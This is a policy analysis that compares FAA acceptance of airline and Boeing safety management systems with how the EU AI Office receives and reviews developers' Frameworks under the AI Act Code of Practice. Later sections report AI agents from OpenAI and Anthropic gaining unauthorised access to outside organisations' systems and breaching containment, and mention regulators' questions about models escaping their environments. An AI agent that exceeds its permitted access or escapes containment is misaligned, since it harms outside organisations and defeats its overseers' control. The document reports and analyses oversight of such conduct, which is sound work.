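Boeing was also slow to deal with a second hazard, the inexperience of its workforce. After the MAX crashes and the pandemic, Boeing lost many experienced workers and then hired quickly, often choosing people who had never worked in aerospace. A production executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 per cent within a decade. An SMS is supposed to assess changes like this before they cause trouble, but Boeing's head of quality did not know of any such assessment. By early 2023, experienced workers were reporting that newer ones needed more training. Partly in response, Boeing began another risk exercise, on training, which was unfinished when it built the Alaska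 Airlines aircraft. On the two days when the plug was open, the most experienced member of the door team was on leave.

The NTSB also interviewed 15 people connected with the production line, including managers and contractors, and none could say what an SMS was. The investigators wanted to survey many more employees about safety culture, but a seven-week strike at Boeing interfered, and they decided they could not assess the culture from so few interviews.

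The NTSB's final report describes Boeing's SMS as "an immature program that lacked formal FAA oversight". The press release, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, calls it "inadequate". "Immature" is more informative because Boeing had not finished building the system and did not expect to integrate it fully into the production line until 2025.

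The FAA agreed to all 16 of the Inspector General's recommendations on its oversight of Boeing, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. One was to set up procedures for periodically evaluating Boeing's SMS, including how it connects to the quality system. The FAA's target dates for most of the work ran from September 2025 to March 2028, which is more than seven years after it accepted the SMS. The NTSB separately asked the FAA to convene an independent panel on safety culture at Boeing's airliner business, according to the NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*.

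### A weak test, weak surveillance or decay

An accepted SMS can turn out badly because the authority's test was too easy, because nobody checked the system afterwards, or because a system that once worked got worse. If the test was too easy, the authority should require more before accepting a system. Better surveillance would address the other two problems, but to tell whether a system has got worse, the authority also needs a record of how well it worked earlier.

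In both cases, there is some evidence that the test for acceptance was weak. The FAA's own SMS office was concerned that Southwest might have devised a process that let it bypass the risk assessments that Part 5 required. If so, the design was flawed, and a reviewer should have caught this before acceptance. Boeing's operating procedures showed that its SMS was separate from its older safety processes, though Boeing may have written some of those procedures after December 2020. A tougher reviewer could have asked how the people running the SMS would learn of a missing part on the factory floor.

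But no test at that stage could have shown whether Boeing's workers would understand the system, because it was new or not yet running. It also could not have shown that Southwest would later skip the risk assessment for pilot training. Both failures arose in use, so only later inspections could have found them.

There is a stronger case that surveillance was weak, though a shortage of inspections was not the main cause. FAA policy required 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, and the FAA did more than 300. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged non-compliances, none of which specifically mentioned the instruction on removals. Nobody was asking why the same kinds of mistake kept recurring. Inspectors checked individual parts and processes, often ones they knew from earlier jobs, and mostly during the weekday first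 shift.

When inspectors found a mistake, they sometimes accepted a poor explanation for it. Boeing attributed repeated problems at one supplier to "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset". The FAA accepted this explanation at least three times, along with corrective actions that addressed inspection but not the mindset. Even regular FAA reviews of the SMS might have achieved little if the reviewers had accepted explanations like this one.

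FAA managers could also misread their own evidence. In August 2023, officials began the process of letting Boeing employees issue airworthiness certificates on the FAA's behalf again. The official who drafted the request cited a steady improvement in quality. The DOT Office of Inspector General ran a regression on the FAA's 737 inspection data and found that the average number of problems per aircraft had risen by nearly three over about two and a half years. The FAA had not yet returned the authority to Boeing when the door plug blew out.

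Decay is the hardest of the three to support. Showing that an SMS decayed requires evidence that it once worked, and neither company's record contains any. The FAA knew about Southwest's baggage errors before the March 2018 deadline, and Boeing's system was still being built. Boeing's loss of experienced workers was a kind of decay, but in the workforce rather than the SMS, and Boeing's response through the SMS came too late. Parts of either system may have worked well for a while and then got worse, but nobody can now tell because the FAA kept no regular assessments of how well they were working.

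### Evidence in favour of acceptance

The Inspector General examined Southwest because of a complaint and a fatal accident, and the NTSB investigated Boeing because part of an aircraft had fallen off. The two cases show that a company with an accepted SMS can still have serious safety problems, but not how common this is, because investigators seldom spend 18 months on an airline where nothing has gone wrong. Other airlines may have received useful criticism during the FAA's review and fixed their systems without anyone writing a report.

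Southwest's rate of baggage errors later fell below 0.5% and had stayed there since September 2020, according to data the Department of Transportation reported in 2022. The Inspector General checked the figures and closed that recommendation. By then Southwest had introduced new technology for counting bags, and the FAA had increased its surveillance and proposed a $3.92 million penalty in a related case about aircraft weights. (Southwest paid $200,000, and the FAA deferred the rest because of the airline's corrective actions.) Any of these could account for the improvement. Acceptance of the SMS is an unlikely cause, because the errors continued for about two years afterwards.

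The June 2021 audit of Boeing came closest in either case to a review that found gaps in an SMS. Its suggestion about suppliers was good, because the rivets that led to the door plug being opened were a supplier's work. But the FAA did not formally review the SMS again, so it had no systematic way to know whether Boeing had acted on the advice.

The FAA also claims more broadly, in a passage the panel's report quotes, that SMSs can deliver "real safety and financial benefits" and that some participants noticed these early on. Even if true, this would not show that official acceptance adds anything, because a company might get the same benefits from an SMS that no regulator had looked at.

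A researcher measuring the effect of acceptance would want to compare similar companies with accepted and unaccepted systems. This is hard to do with US airlines because the 2015 rule put them all through the same procedure with the same deadline. Before that, most had joined the FAA's pilot project voluntarily, and airlines that volunteer for a safety programme may well be safer to begin with.

Accident counts are a poor measure because fatal airline accidents in the US are rare. The passenger on Southwest Flight 1380 was the first to die in an accident on a US airline in more than nine years, and the accident happened about five weeks after the deadline for having an SMS. Someone who compared deaths before and after the deadline could wrongly conclude that SMSs had made flying more dangerous. A useful study would have to count something more frequent, such as loading errors, unstable landings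 or repeat findings by inspectors, and start before the authority reviewed the systems.

The FAA's 2024 rule may provide a better comparison. The FAA assesses a new charter company's SMS before the company flies, while established companies only file a declaration. If inspectors examined both groups with the same questions after May 2027, they could see whether the reviewed companies had fewer gaps. The comparison would be imperfect, since new and established companies differ in experience, size and staff, but it would test the review, which none of the investigations of Southwest and Boeing set out to do.

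## How a Framework reaches the AI Office

Under the Code of Practice, even a developer releasing its first model is in roughly the position of an established US charter company. Each judges its own system and informs its regulator. The developer can finish the procedure and release its model without learning the AI Office's opinion of its Framework.

### The company confirms its own Framework

The developer first notifies the Commission about the model. Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires this within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of the developer learning that it will. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission tells developers to notify the AI Office "without delay". The developer does not have to attach a Framework, and if this is its first such model, it may not have written one yet.

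The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets two deadlines for the Framework. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must have "confirmed" it no later than four weeks after the notification and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Both deadlines apply, so the signatory must confirm the Framework by whichever comes first.

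The company, not a regulator, confirms a Framework. The glossary defines "confirmed" as having "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", and the Code leaves those procedures to the company. The company must explain in the Framework how it will determine that an updated version is confirmed. One developer might require a vote of its board's risk committee, and another might leave the decision to its chief executive.

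The Code does constrain how a company organises the people around this decision. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must assign four responsibilities and describe in its Framework who holds them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A larger company is presumed to have divided them properly if, among other things, a board committee or independent body oversees risk and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. But the Code does not specify which of these people must approve the Framework, so a company with a well-separated risk function could still let its head of product give the final confirmation.

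The Commission's October 2026 report includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities and draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. The report is close to EASA's acceptable means of compliance in its level of detail, but it carries less weight because it only offers recommendations on how to interpret one commitment.

Once the company has confirmed its Framework, it has five business days under Measure 1.4 to give the AI Office unredacted access. The Office must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the Act. It must also treat a company's statements about future plans as subject to change, so a company that expects to reach its next risk tier in 2029 is not committed to that date. A signatory must publish a summary of its Framework only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it may remove commercially sensitive details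 and anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

### A first Framework from notification to release

Suppose a company with no Framework notifies the Commission of a new model on Monday 26 April 2027, plans to release it six weeks later, and uses all the time the Code allows at each step.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | What the AI Office then has |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April | Notifies the Commission of the model | The notification |
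| 24 May | Confirms its Framework, on the last day that both deadlines allow | Still only the notification |
| 31 May | Gives the Office access to the Framework | The Framework |
| 7 June | Releases the model and sends an interim Model Report | The Framework and the interim report |
| 28 June | Sends the full Model Report, if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith | All the documents |

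The Office would have the Framework for seven days before the release. If it arrived on the evening of 31 May, officials would have four full working days to read it. An official might conclude on the Wednesday that the company's highest tier for biological risk was far too lenient, and phone the company to say so. The company could still release the model the following Monday, because it does not have to wait for the Office's view.

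Even the seven days are slightly uncertain, because Samwald and colleagues do not define "business days". In 2027, 31 May is Memorial Day in the United States. A Californian company that counted American business days would have until 1 June to provide access, which would leave the Office six days instead of seven.

This example shows the minimum, and many companies will probably submit earlier. Training a large model can take months, so a developer will often know that a model will cross the threshold long before it can sell it. If the same company notified the Commission on 26 April but released the model on 25 October, it would still have to confirm its Framework within four weeks, by 24 May. The Office would have the document for 21 weeks before release. A company that notified only three weeks before release would have to confirm its Framework within a week, and the Office would again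 have the document for about seven days before release.

An early Framework gives the Office time to review it, but the company has to write it before knowing what the finished model can do. That matters less because a Framework describes a process rather than a single model. The Office could use those 21 weeks to question whether the tiers are measurable or whether the planned safeguards are strong enough. It would have to wait for the Model Report to learn which tier the new model had reached.

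### Updates and the yearly assessment

The Office may lose its guaranteed week before a release once a company already has a Framework. Measure 1.3, on updates, does not require the company to finish an update by any set time before a release. Suppose the company in the example already had a Framework and loosened one of its acceptance criteria on Friday 4 June. It would have until Friday 11 June to show the new version to the Office. By then the model would have been on the market for four days.

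Measure 1.1 could also be read more strictly. It requires a company to have confirmed "the Framework" two weeks before it places "the model" on the market, which arguably covers any version the company relies on for the release. The text does not settle this, but the stricter reading fits the purpose of the deadline better. Otherwise, a company could confirm a cautious Framework on time and replace it with a more permissive one just before release. Under the Code, signatories are to read the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance, so it would be useful for the Office to publish its own interpretation.

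The yearly assessment of the Framework has two parts. In the first, the company considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and sell them over the next 12 months. In the second, it checks whether it has followed its own Framework. It must list any breaches since the last assessment, give the reasons for them, and plan how to fix anything that might lead to more.

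An inspector would probably find the second part of the assessment more interesting than the Framework itself, because it is evidence of whether the system is, in aviation terms, operating and not merely present. But Measure 1.4 gives the Office access only to the Framework and its updates, and does not mention the assessment. A company that skipped an evaluation at one of its trigger points would have to record the lapse, but Measure 1.4 would not require it to send the record to the Office. The Office might learn of the lapse from the changelog if the company amended its Framework as a result. Otherwise, the Office would have to ask. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of their key decisions and processes so that they can produce the evidence on request, much as a US airline does for the FAA.

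### The Model Report can arrive after the model

Under Measure 7.7, the company should give the Office access to the Model Report, through a public link or a secure channel, by the time it places the model on the market. Unlike the Framework, the report may contain redactions if national security laws require them.

To make releases easier, the Code lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The 28 June date in the example includes this delay.

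The good-faith condition is the only part of these notification procedures that depends on the Office's opinion of the company. The Office does not have to form a view of the model or the Framework, and a company it found not to be acting in good faith would lose only the extra time for its paperwork. The Code does not specify how or by when the Office should communicate its opinion. A company that hears nothing may assume that the Office has no objection, as US companies sometimes do when an FAA inspector does not reply.

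The interim report must give the company's detailed reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also covers how the company decided to proceed and any developments that change the wider risk landscape, such as a much cheaper training method. It does not have to include the full evaluation results, the sample inputs and outputs, the description of the safeguards or the reports from external evaluators. The Office may therefore have the company's argument without most of the supporting evidence for the first three weeks after release.

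Later updates follow a similar order. If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market, for example by giving it access to new tools, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the Model Report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the Office access to the updated report. For its most capable models, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

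A company can also benefit once the AI Office has received its Model Report. The Code allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, called a safe reference model. A model can serve as the reference if the company has completed the full assessment and judged the risks acceptable, and if "the AI Office has received its Model Report". The company must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks are unacceptable.

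A developer might release a large model and, two months later, a smaller and cheaper version of it. If the smaller model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and raises no materially different danger, the developer can treat it as similarly safe. The developer then does not have to publish a summary of the new Model Report, update that report every six months, or give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. These exemptions are sensible if the assessment of the large model was sound, but the Office need not have agreed that it was, or even have read the large model's report. An error in the first assessment could carry over to the smaller model, and the developer would do less of the checking that might reveal it.

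### The Commission does not have four weeks to decide

Some readers take the Code to mean that the Commission rules on each Framework. Borg Bugeja (2026) writes in *The AI Act Code Of Practice*, a summary for the advisory firm BDO Malta, that providers must submit their Framework and risk assessments to the Commission at least two weeks before release. According to the summary, the Commission then has up to four weeks to confirm that the Framework meets the legal requirements.

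Both periods come from Measure 1.1 and are deadlines for the company. The company confirms the Framework, and the four weeks run from its notification of the model. This is easy to misread because the sentence about confirming the Framework refers to notifying the Commission, and "confirmed" is defined twenty pages later, in the glossary.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that this is an approval procedure. If a company submitted its Framework two weeks before release and the Commission had four weeks to respond, the response could arrive two weeks after the model was on the market. An approval procedure would have to bar the company from releasing the model until the Commission responded, and neither Measure 1.1 nor Borg Bugeja's account of it includes such a bar.

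A company that made this error might delay a release while it waited for a letter that the Commission has no duty to send. A customer that read that a developer had a "confirmed" Framework might believe that an official had checked it. That misunderstanding would be worse, because the customer might then do less checking of its own.

Borg Bugeja also refers to "high-risk AI models", which merges two categories in the AI Act. High risk is a category of AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while systemic risk concerns general-purpose models. The difference matters because some high-risk systems do have to pass an outside check before release. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the text on the AI Act website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, makes the AI Office responsible for pre-market tests and assessments of some of these systems. They include certain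 systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and that the Act requires a third party to assess. Independent bodies will carry out these tests and assessments on the Commission's behalf. According to the regulation's recitals, the purpose is to enable these systems to reach the EU market.

A developer might therefore need an outside assessment before selling an emotion-recognition system, but not before releasing the more widely used model the system is built on. The main requirements for such high-risk systems apply only from 2 December 2027. Still, the provision shows that EU lawmakers were willing to make the AI Office responsible for a check before release, but did not extend that check to the models themselves.

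### What following the Code proves

The Code states in the first of its specific objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (Samwald et al.). The Code is a guide to demonstrating compliance, and the AI Office can still find that a signatory following every measure has fallen short.

Under the AI Act, a developer that complies with a European harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. A signatory to the Code has no such presumption for the Code as a whole, although the Code contains a few narrow presumptions about its own measures, such as the one on dividing responsibilities.

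The main legal benefit of signing the Code is more predictable supervision. In its invitation to providers, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A dispute over a company's biological risk tier would then begin with fairly specific questions, such as whether the tier is measurable and whether the company has justified it, rather than with the Act's much broader duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

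The Commission and the AI Board have endorsed the Code, not any company's Framework. On 1 August 2025, the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, which contain the duties for general-purpose models, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, where the member states are represented, also confirmed that the Code was an adequate tool for compliance. Thirteen experts had written the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission and the Board could judge whether defining measurable tiers was a reasonable way to manage systemic risk, but that judgment did not establish whether a particular company had put its tiers in the right place.

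An aviation authority examines how an airline has applied an endorsed method before it issues the certificate. For an AI developer, the procedure ends with the endorsement unless the Office chooses to look further.

The Act as originally adopted (European Union, 2024) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal decision, and give it "a general validity within the Union". The opinion of August 2025 was a milder instrument than an implementing act. The July 2026 amendment removed the approval power from Article 56(6). The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

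Under the deleted power, the Commission would have approved the code's common text, not each company's Framework. Approval would have given the code more legal force, but each signatory would still have confirmed its own Framework.

The assessment of the Code dates from August 2025, and AI models have changed a great deal since then, so it will also become less informative with time. The amended Act requires the Commission and the Board to monitor regularly whether the Code is achieving its objectives. The chairs who led the drafting had gone further in their statement accompanying the Commission's chapter, recommending that the text be reviewed and updated on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Each signatory has to keep its own Framework at the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Signatories first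 decide for themselves what that means, and the Office can ask them to justify their choices.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had some 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Six of the 21 are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other fifteen are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these fifteen probably have no model with systemic risk and so do not need a Framework.

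To sign, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. The Commission confirms the signature, then adds the company to the list of signatories. The Commission's published instructions do not mention any review of how the company manages risk, so the list shows which companies have made the commitment but not how well they are keeping it.

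The signatories also have a taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help them apply the Code consistently. A developer may learn there how the Office interprets a measure before writing its own Framework. US charter operators wanted something similar when they asked the FAA for a phased procedure. But discussion among signatories does not replace comments on a company's own draft, and the Code does not require the Office to give such comments.

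Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and neither it nor the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were on the September 2026 list. Bertuzzi reported that the US government had criticised the Commission's endorsement of the Code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing is legally voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties if it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

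### Developers outside the Code

Under Article 55(2) of the Act, developers that rely on neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". For example, a developer might estimate the probability and cost of cyber attacks directly instead of using risk tiers for cyber offence. It would have to show the Commission that this method met the same legal duty.

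The words "for assessment by the Commission" make this sound more like acceptance than anything in the signatories' procedure does. The developer has to make its case to the Commission, which is evidently meant to evaluate it. But the article does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer, require a positive finding, or prevent the developer from releasing the model in the meantime. Aviation's rule on alternative means of compliance is stricter, because a certified European operator may not use its alternative until the authority has approved it, while a developer outside the Code can use its own method from the first day.

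Article 55(2) therefore mostly determines who has to justify their method, and does not amount to acceptance. A signatory can point to a text the Commission has already found adequate, while a developer outside the Code has to establish that its method is good enough.

In practice, the procedure could occasionally lead to something close to acceptance. If the Commission studied a developer's method and wrote back that it was adequate, the developer would have an official finding about its own risk management, which the signatories' procedure never requires the Commission to give. Companies that had refused to sign could then receive clearer answers than those that had signed, which would be odd. However, Article 55(2) does not oblige the Commission to send such a letter.

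A company can also use both routes at once. xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it has to give the Office a Framework if it has a model with systemic risk. Because it did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, the Commission expects it to show by other means that it meets those duties.

### The AI Act's dates

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in three stages. They applied from 2 August 2025. The AI Office could enforce them for new models from 2 August 2026 and can enforce them for older models, those already on the market before 2 August 2025, from 2 August 2027, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. A developer that released a model in March 2025 has until August 2027 to make it comply. A developer that released one in October 2025 had duties immediately but faced no enforcement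 until August 2026.

The Commission described the first year as a period of cooperation. In its questions and answers, it promised that if signatories did not fully implement every commitment immediately, the AI Office would regard them as acting in good faith and help them comply fully, rather than accuse them of breaking the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* is slightly more guarded, stating that the Office would "not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments. It gives cybersecurity as an example of something that might take time, which is reasonable because a company cannot rebuild the protection around its models in a few weeks.

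An AI developer did not have to submit a plan in August 2025, and no official had to look at its Framework before the AI Office's enforcement powers began a year later. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA's 2015 rule required approval of each airline's implementation plan, and European maintenance companies had to satisfy an inspector before their transition ended.

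A reviewed milestone at the start would have been hard to arrange, because the Commission published the Code only 23 days before the duties applied and companies could not have finished a plan based on it by then. A checkpoint in early 2026 would have been more realistic. The Office could have read each signatory's first Framework and sent comments while it was still treating mistakes as honest ones. Companies could ask for that kind of help during the first year, but a company that wrongly believed its tiers were measurable had little reason to ask.

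## What the AI Office does with a Framework after receiving it

The Code does not specify what the AI Office must do after receiving a Framework, and the Commission does not appear to have publicly described how its officials read one. Outsiders have to infer the practice from official statements, press reports and the remarks of a lawyer who represents developers. Until August 2026, the Office relied on informal contact. Since then it has also sent formal requests for information, first to a large group of companies and then to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

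### Informal contact before enforcement

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, similarly said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some developers over the preceding months.

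Neither of them mentions officials going through a company's Framework with the company. Some probably did, because it would be odd to discuss safety with a signatory for months without bringing up the document that describes its safety process. But if an official said on the phone that a company's risk tiers looked reasonable, the company had no decision to rely on, and another official could take a different view a year later.

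Informal contact also depends on companies being willing to reply. Some developers did not answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright, and Euractiv reported that they were among those that received formal requests in August.

The Commission had also planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists until it gained its full investigative powers, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it only appointed the panel's members in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*), so for about ten of the twelve months there was no panel to send alerts.

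The European Commission published a checklist on risk responsibilities in October 2026. A developer can compare its Framework with the checklist, but it won't learn what the AI Office thought of the Framework it sent. The Office has also reported on a workshop about how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

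In October 2026, Virkkunen told Reuters that regulators were giving companies guidance on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for it (interview carried by Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). This guidance may be the closest thing to official comments on a Framework, since a Framework has to describe when and how the developer will evaluate its models. It is unclear whether the guidance was tailored to individual companies.

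### The requests of 24 August 2026

The Office headed its first formal letters "Simple request for information", a title Mätzler considers misleading. Mätzler infers from the questions that the Office expects providers to have used the first year to work out whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk, write the required documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties under Article 55.

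Virkkunen described the safety questions to Euractiv two days after the Office sent them. On security, the Commission asked how developers protect their models, and the buildings and equipment that house them, so that neither a person nor an AI can steal the model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

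A signatory's Framework and Model Reports should already cover much of this. The Office may have wanted more detail than those documents contain, or it may have written the questions mainly for companies that had not sent any. A press report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation, since it says the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office.

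Published accounts differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received copyright questions and that some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. The Reuters story in Dunya News reports that more than 30 companies received safety questions in late August and questions about copyright and transparency later. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) refers only to "dozens" of companies.

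Euractiv's version is more plausible. Only 5 to 15 providers are expected to come under the Code's safety chapter, so 30 would be a surprisingly large number to question about systemic risk. Euractiv's version also fits Mätzler's account, in which only providers of models with systemic risk received the additional questions. The Office probably wrote to more than 30 companies and asked only some of them about safety.

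Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that the Commission had also requested information from Chinese developers. For those that have not signed the Code, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, a formal request may give the Office its first information about how they manage risk.

Some of the developers that the Office knows best may not have received a request in August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already talking closely to some of them. In September, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, according to Cornelißen. A developer that received no request might have satisfied the Office about everything on the list, or might only have been in regular contact with it.

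### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

During the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The Commission made its sharpest public comment on the two companies on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen also quotes Regnier as saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company intends to take. The Office presumably expects the same precision from Frameworks. But Regnier was speaking at a press briefing, not announcing a finding, and in the quoted remarks he did not name a duty that either company had broken.

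In October, the Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office sent the requests after judging those documents insufficient. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not independently verified this.

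The Commission has since confirmed the requests but not the reason for them. In its statement of 25 November, it says that it asked the companies about every instance in which their models had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result. The statement does not mention any volunteered documents.

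Euronews's explanation is plausible, because the Office was already in close contact with both companies and would have had less need for a formal request if it had everything it wanted. Asking for "all instances" also suggests that officials thought their list might be incomplete. But the Office may also have made the requests because it had new things to ask. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and contributed questions to the requests.

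Even if Euronews is right, the Office did not necessarily find either company's Framework inadequate. The reports do not specify which documents the companies volunteered, and a good Framework could still omit most of what an official would want to know about a particular incident. Similarly, an FAA inspector who returns a submission because it is incomplete has not judged the SMS itself.

The Commission's question about changes in risk assessment concerns the Frameworks more directly. The answers could show whether the incidents led the two companies to review their Frameworks early, as the Code may have required, and what they changed.

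OpenAI and Anthropic had replied to the Commission by early December. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

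Formal proceedings would be the Commission's first chance to make an official finding about how a developer manages systemic risk. The rules for these proceedings have been in force since 10 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises them as covering how the Commission opens and closes a case, and how a company gets access to the file and responds in writing to preliminary findings.

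The proceedings could also end without settling whether the Frameworks were good enough. The AI Act exempts research activities, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this exemption covers the testing of models. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of a model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have to close the cases without assessing either company's tiers or safeguards.

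As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced that any developer's Framework was adequate or inadequate. It may have given a company its assessment privately, since it must keep Frameworks confidential. But a developer with a favourable letter would have good reason to publicise it, and none appears to have done so.

### The people available to read Frameworks

Days before the enforcement powers took effect, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In an earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen wrote that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The figures of 36 and over 40 may cover the same unit at different dates, or Virkkunen may have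 included people outside the evaluation team.

If 15 developers have models with systemic risk, a unit of 36 has between two and three people for each. Those people also handle Model Reports, incident reports, answers to information requests and any testing of models. The unit should still have enough people to read every Framework carefully, since each developer has only one and may revise it only once or twice a year. It probably has too few to check regularly whether each developer does what its Framework describes.

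The safety unit may be limited more by its staff's expertise than by their number. Virkkunen wrote that most of the staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They should be able to tell whether a developer's safeguards against theft are serious. But judging whether a tier for biological risk is too lenient requires someone who knows which steps in producing a pathogen are hard.

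The Office has some help with this. Mätzler reports that it appointed a lead scientific adviser when enforcement began, to support the testing and evaluation of models. It also has a scientific panel of 60 members, mostly academics, who serve for 24 months and have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They include Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who are both named as authors on the Code's safety chapter and should know what its requirements were meant to achieve. The panel advises on evaluation methods and alerts the Office to systemic risks, but the Commission does not list reviewing Frameworks among the panel's core tasks. When the panel met on 23 November, it was still settling the scope of its first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control.

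The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. If ENISA shares the results, the Office could compare them with the tier for cyber offence that each developer believes its model has reached. That would be a much better check on a Framework than reading it, because an official can't tell from the document alone whether the developer has put its model in the right tier.

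### How an information request can expose a weak Framework

A request for information can also show officials what a developer did, beyond what its Framework says. Suppose a Framework promises that qualified outside evaluators will test every model before release. Officials would find little to object to in that wording. The Office then asks who the evaluators were, how long they had and what they could use. The developer replies that it hired one firm for four days and gave it the public version of the model, which refuses dangerous requests. The firm therefore could not have found out what the model can do for someone who gets around its safeguards. On aviation's four-level scale, the external evaluation was present, but the developer's answer shows that it was neither suitable nor effective.

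The developer has strong reasons to answer a formal request truthfully. The Commission can test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also impose fines, including for misleading answers, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office is therefore more likely to get useful evidence from a formal request than from the informal conversations of the first year.

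By the time the Office gets this evidence, however, the model may have been in use for months. A developer that released a model in October 2025 could have sold it for ten months before the Office sent its first formal request. The Office could ask questions earlier if it received a Framework well before a release. Some developers would probably delay the release to deal with a serious question, although the Code does not require them to.

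The Office also chooses which developers to question, and it has no published schedule for returning to each one. The FAA, by contrast, adds questions about all four SMS components to an inspector's plan once a charter company has made its declaration. The Office concentrated in August on companies it had little contact with, and in October on two whose incidents had been in the news. These priorities are sensible for a small unit, but a developer with a weak Framework, friendly relations with officials and no public incidents could go a long time without a formal question.

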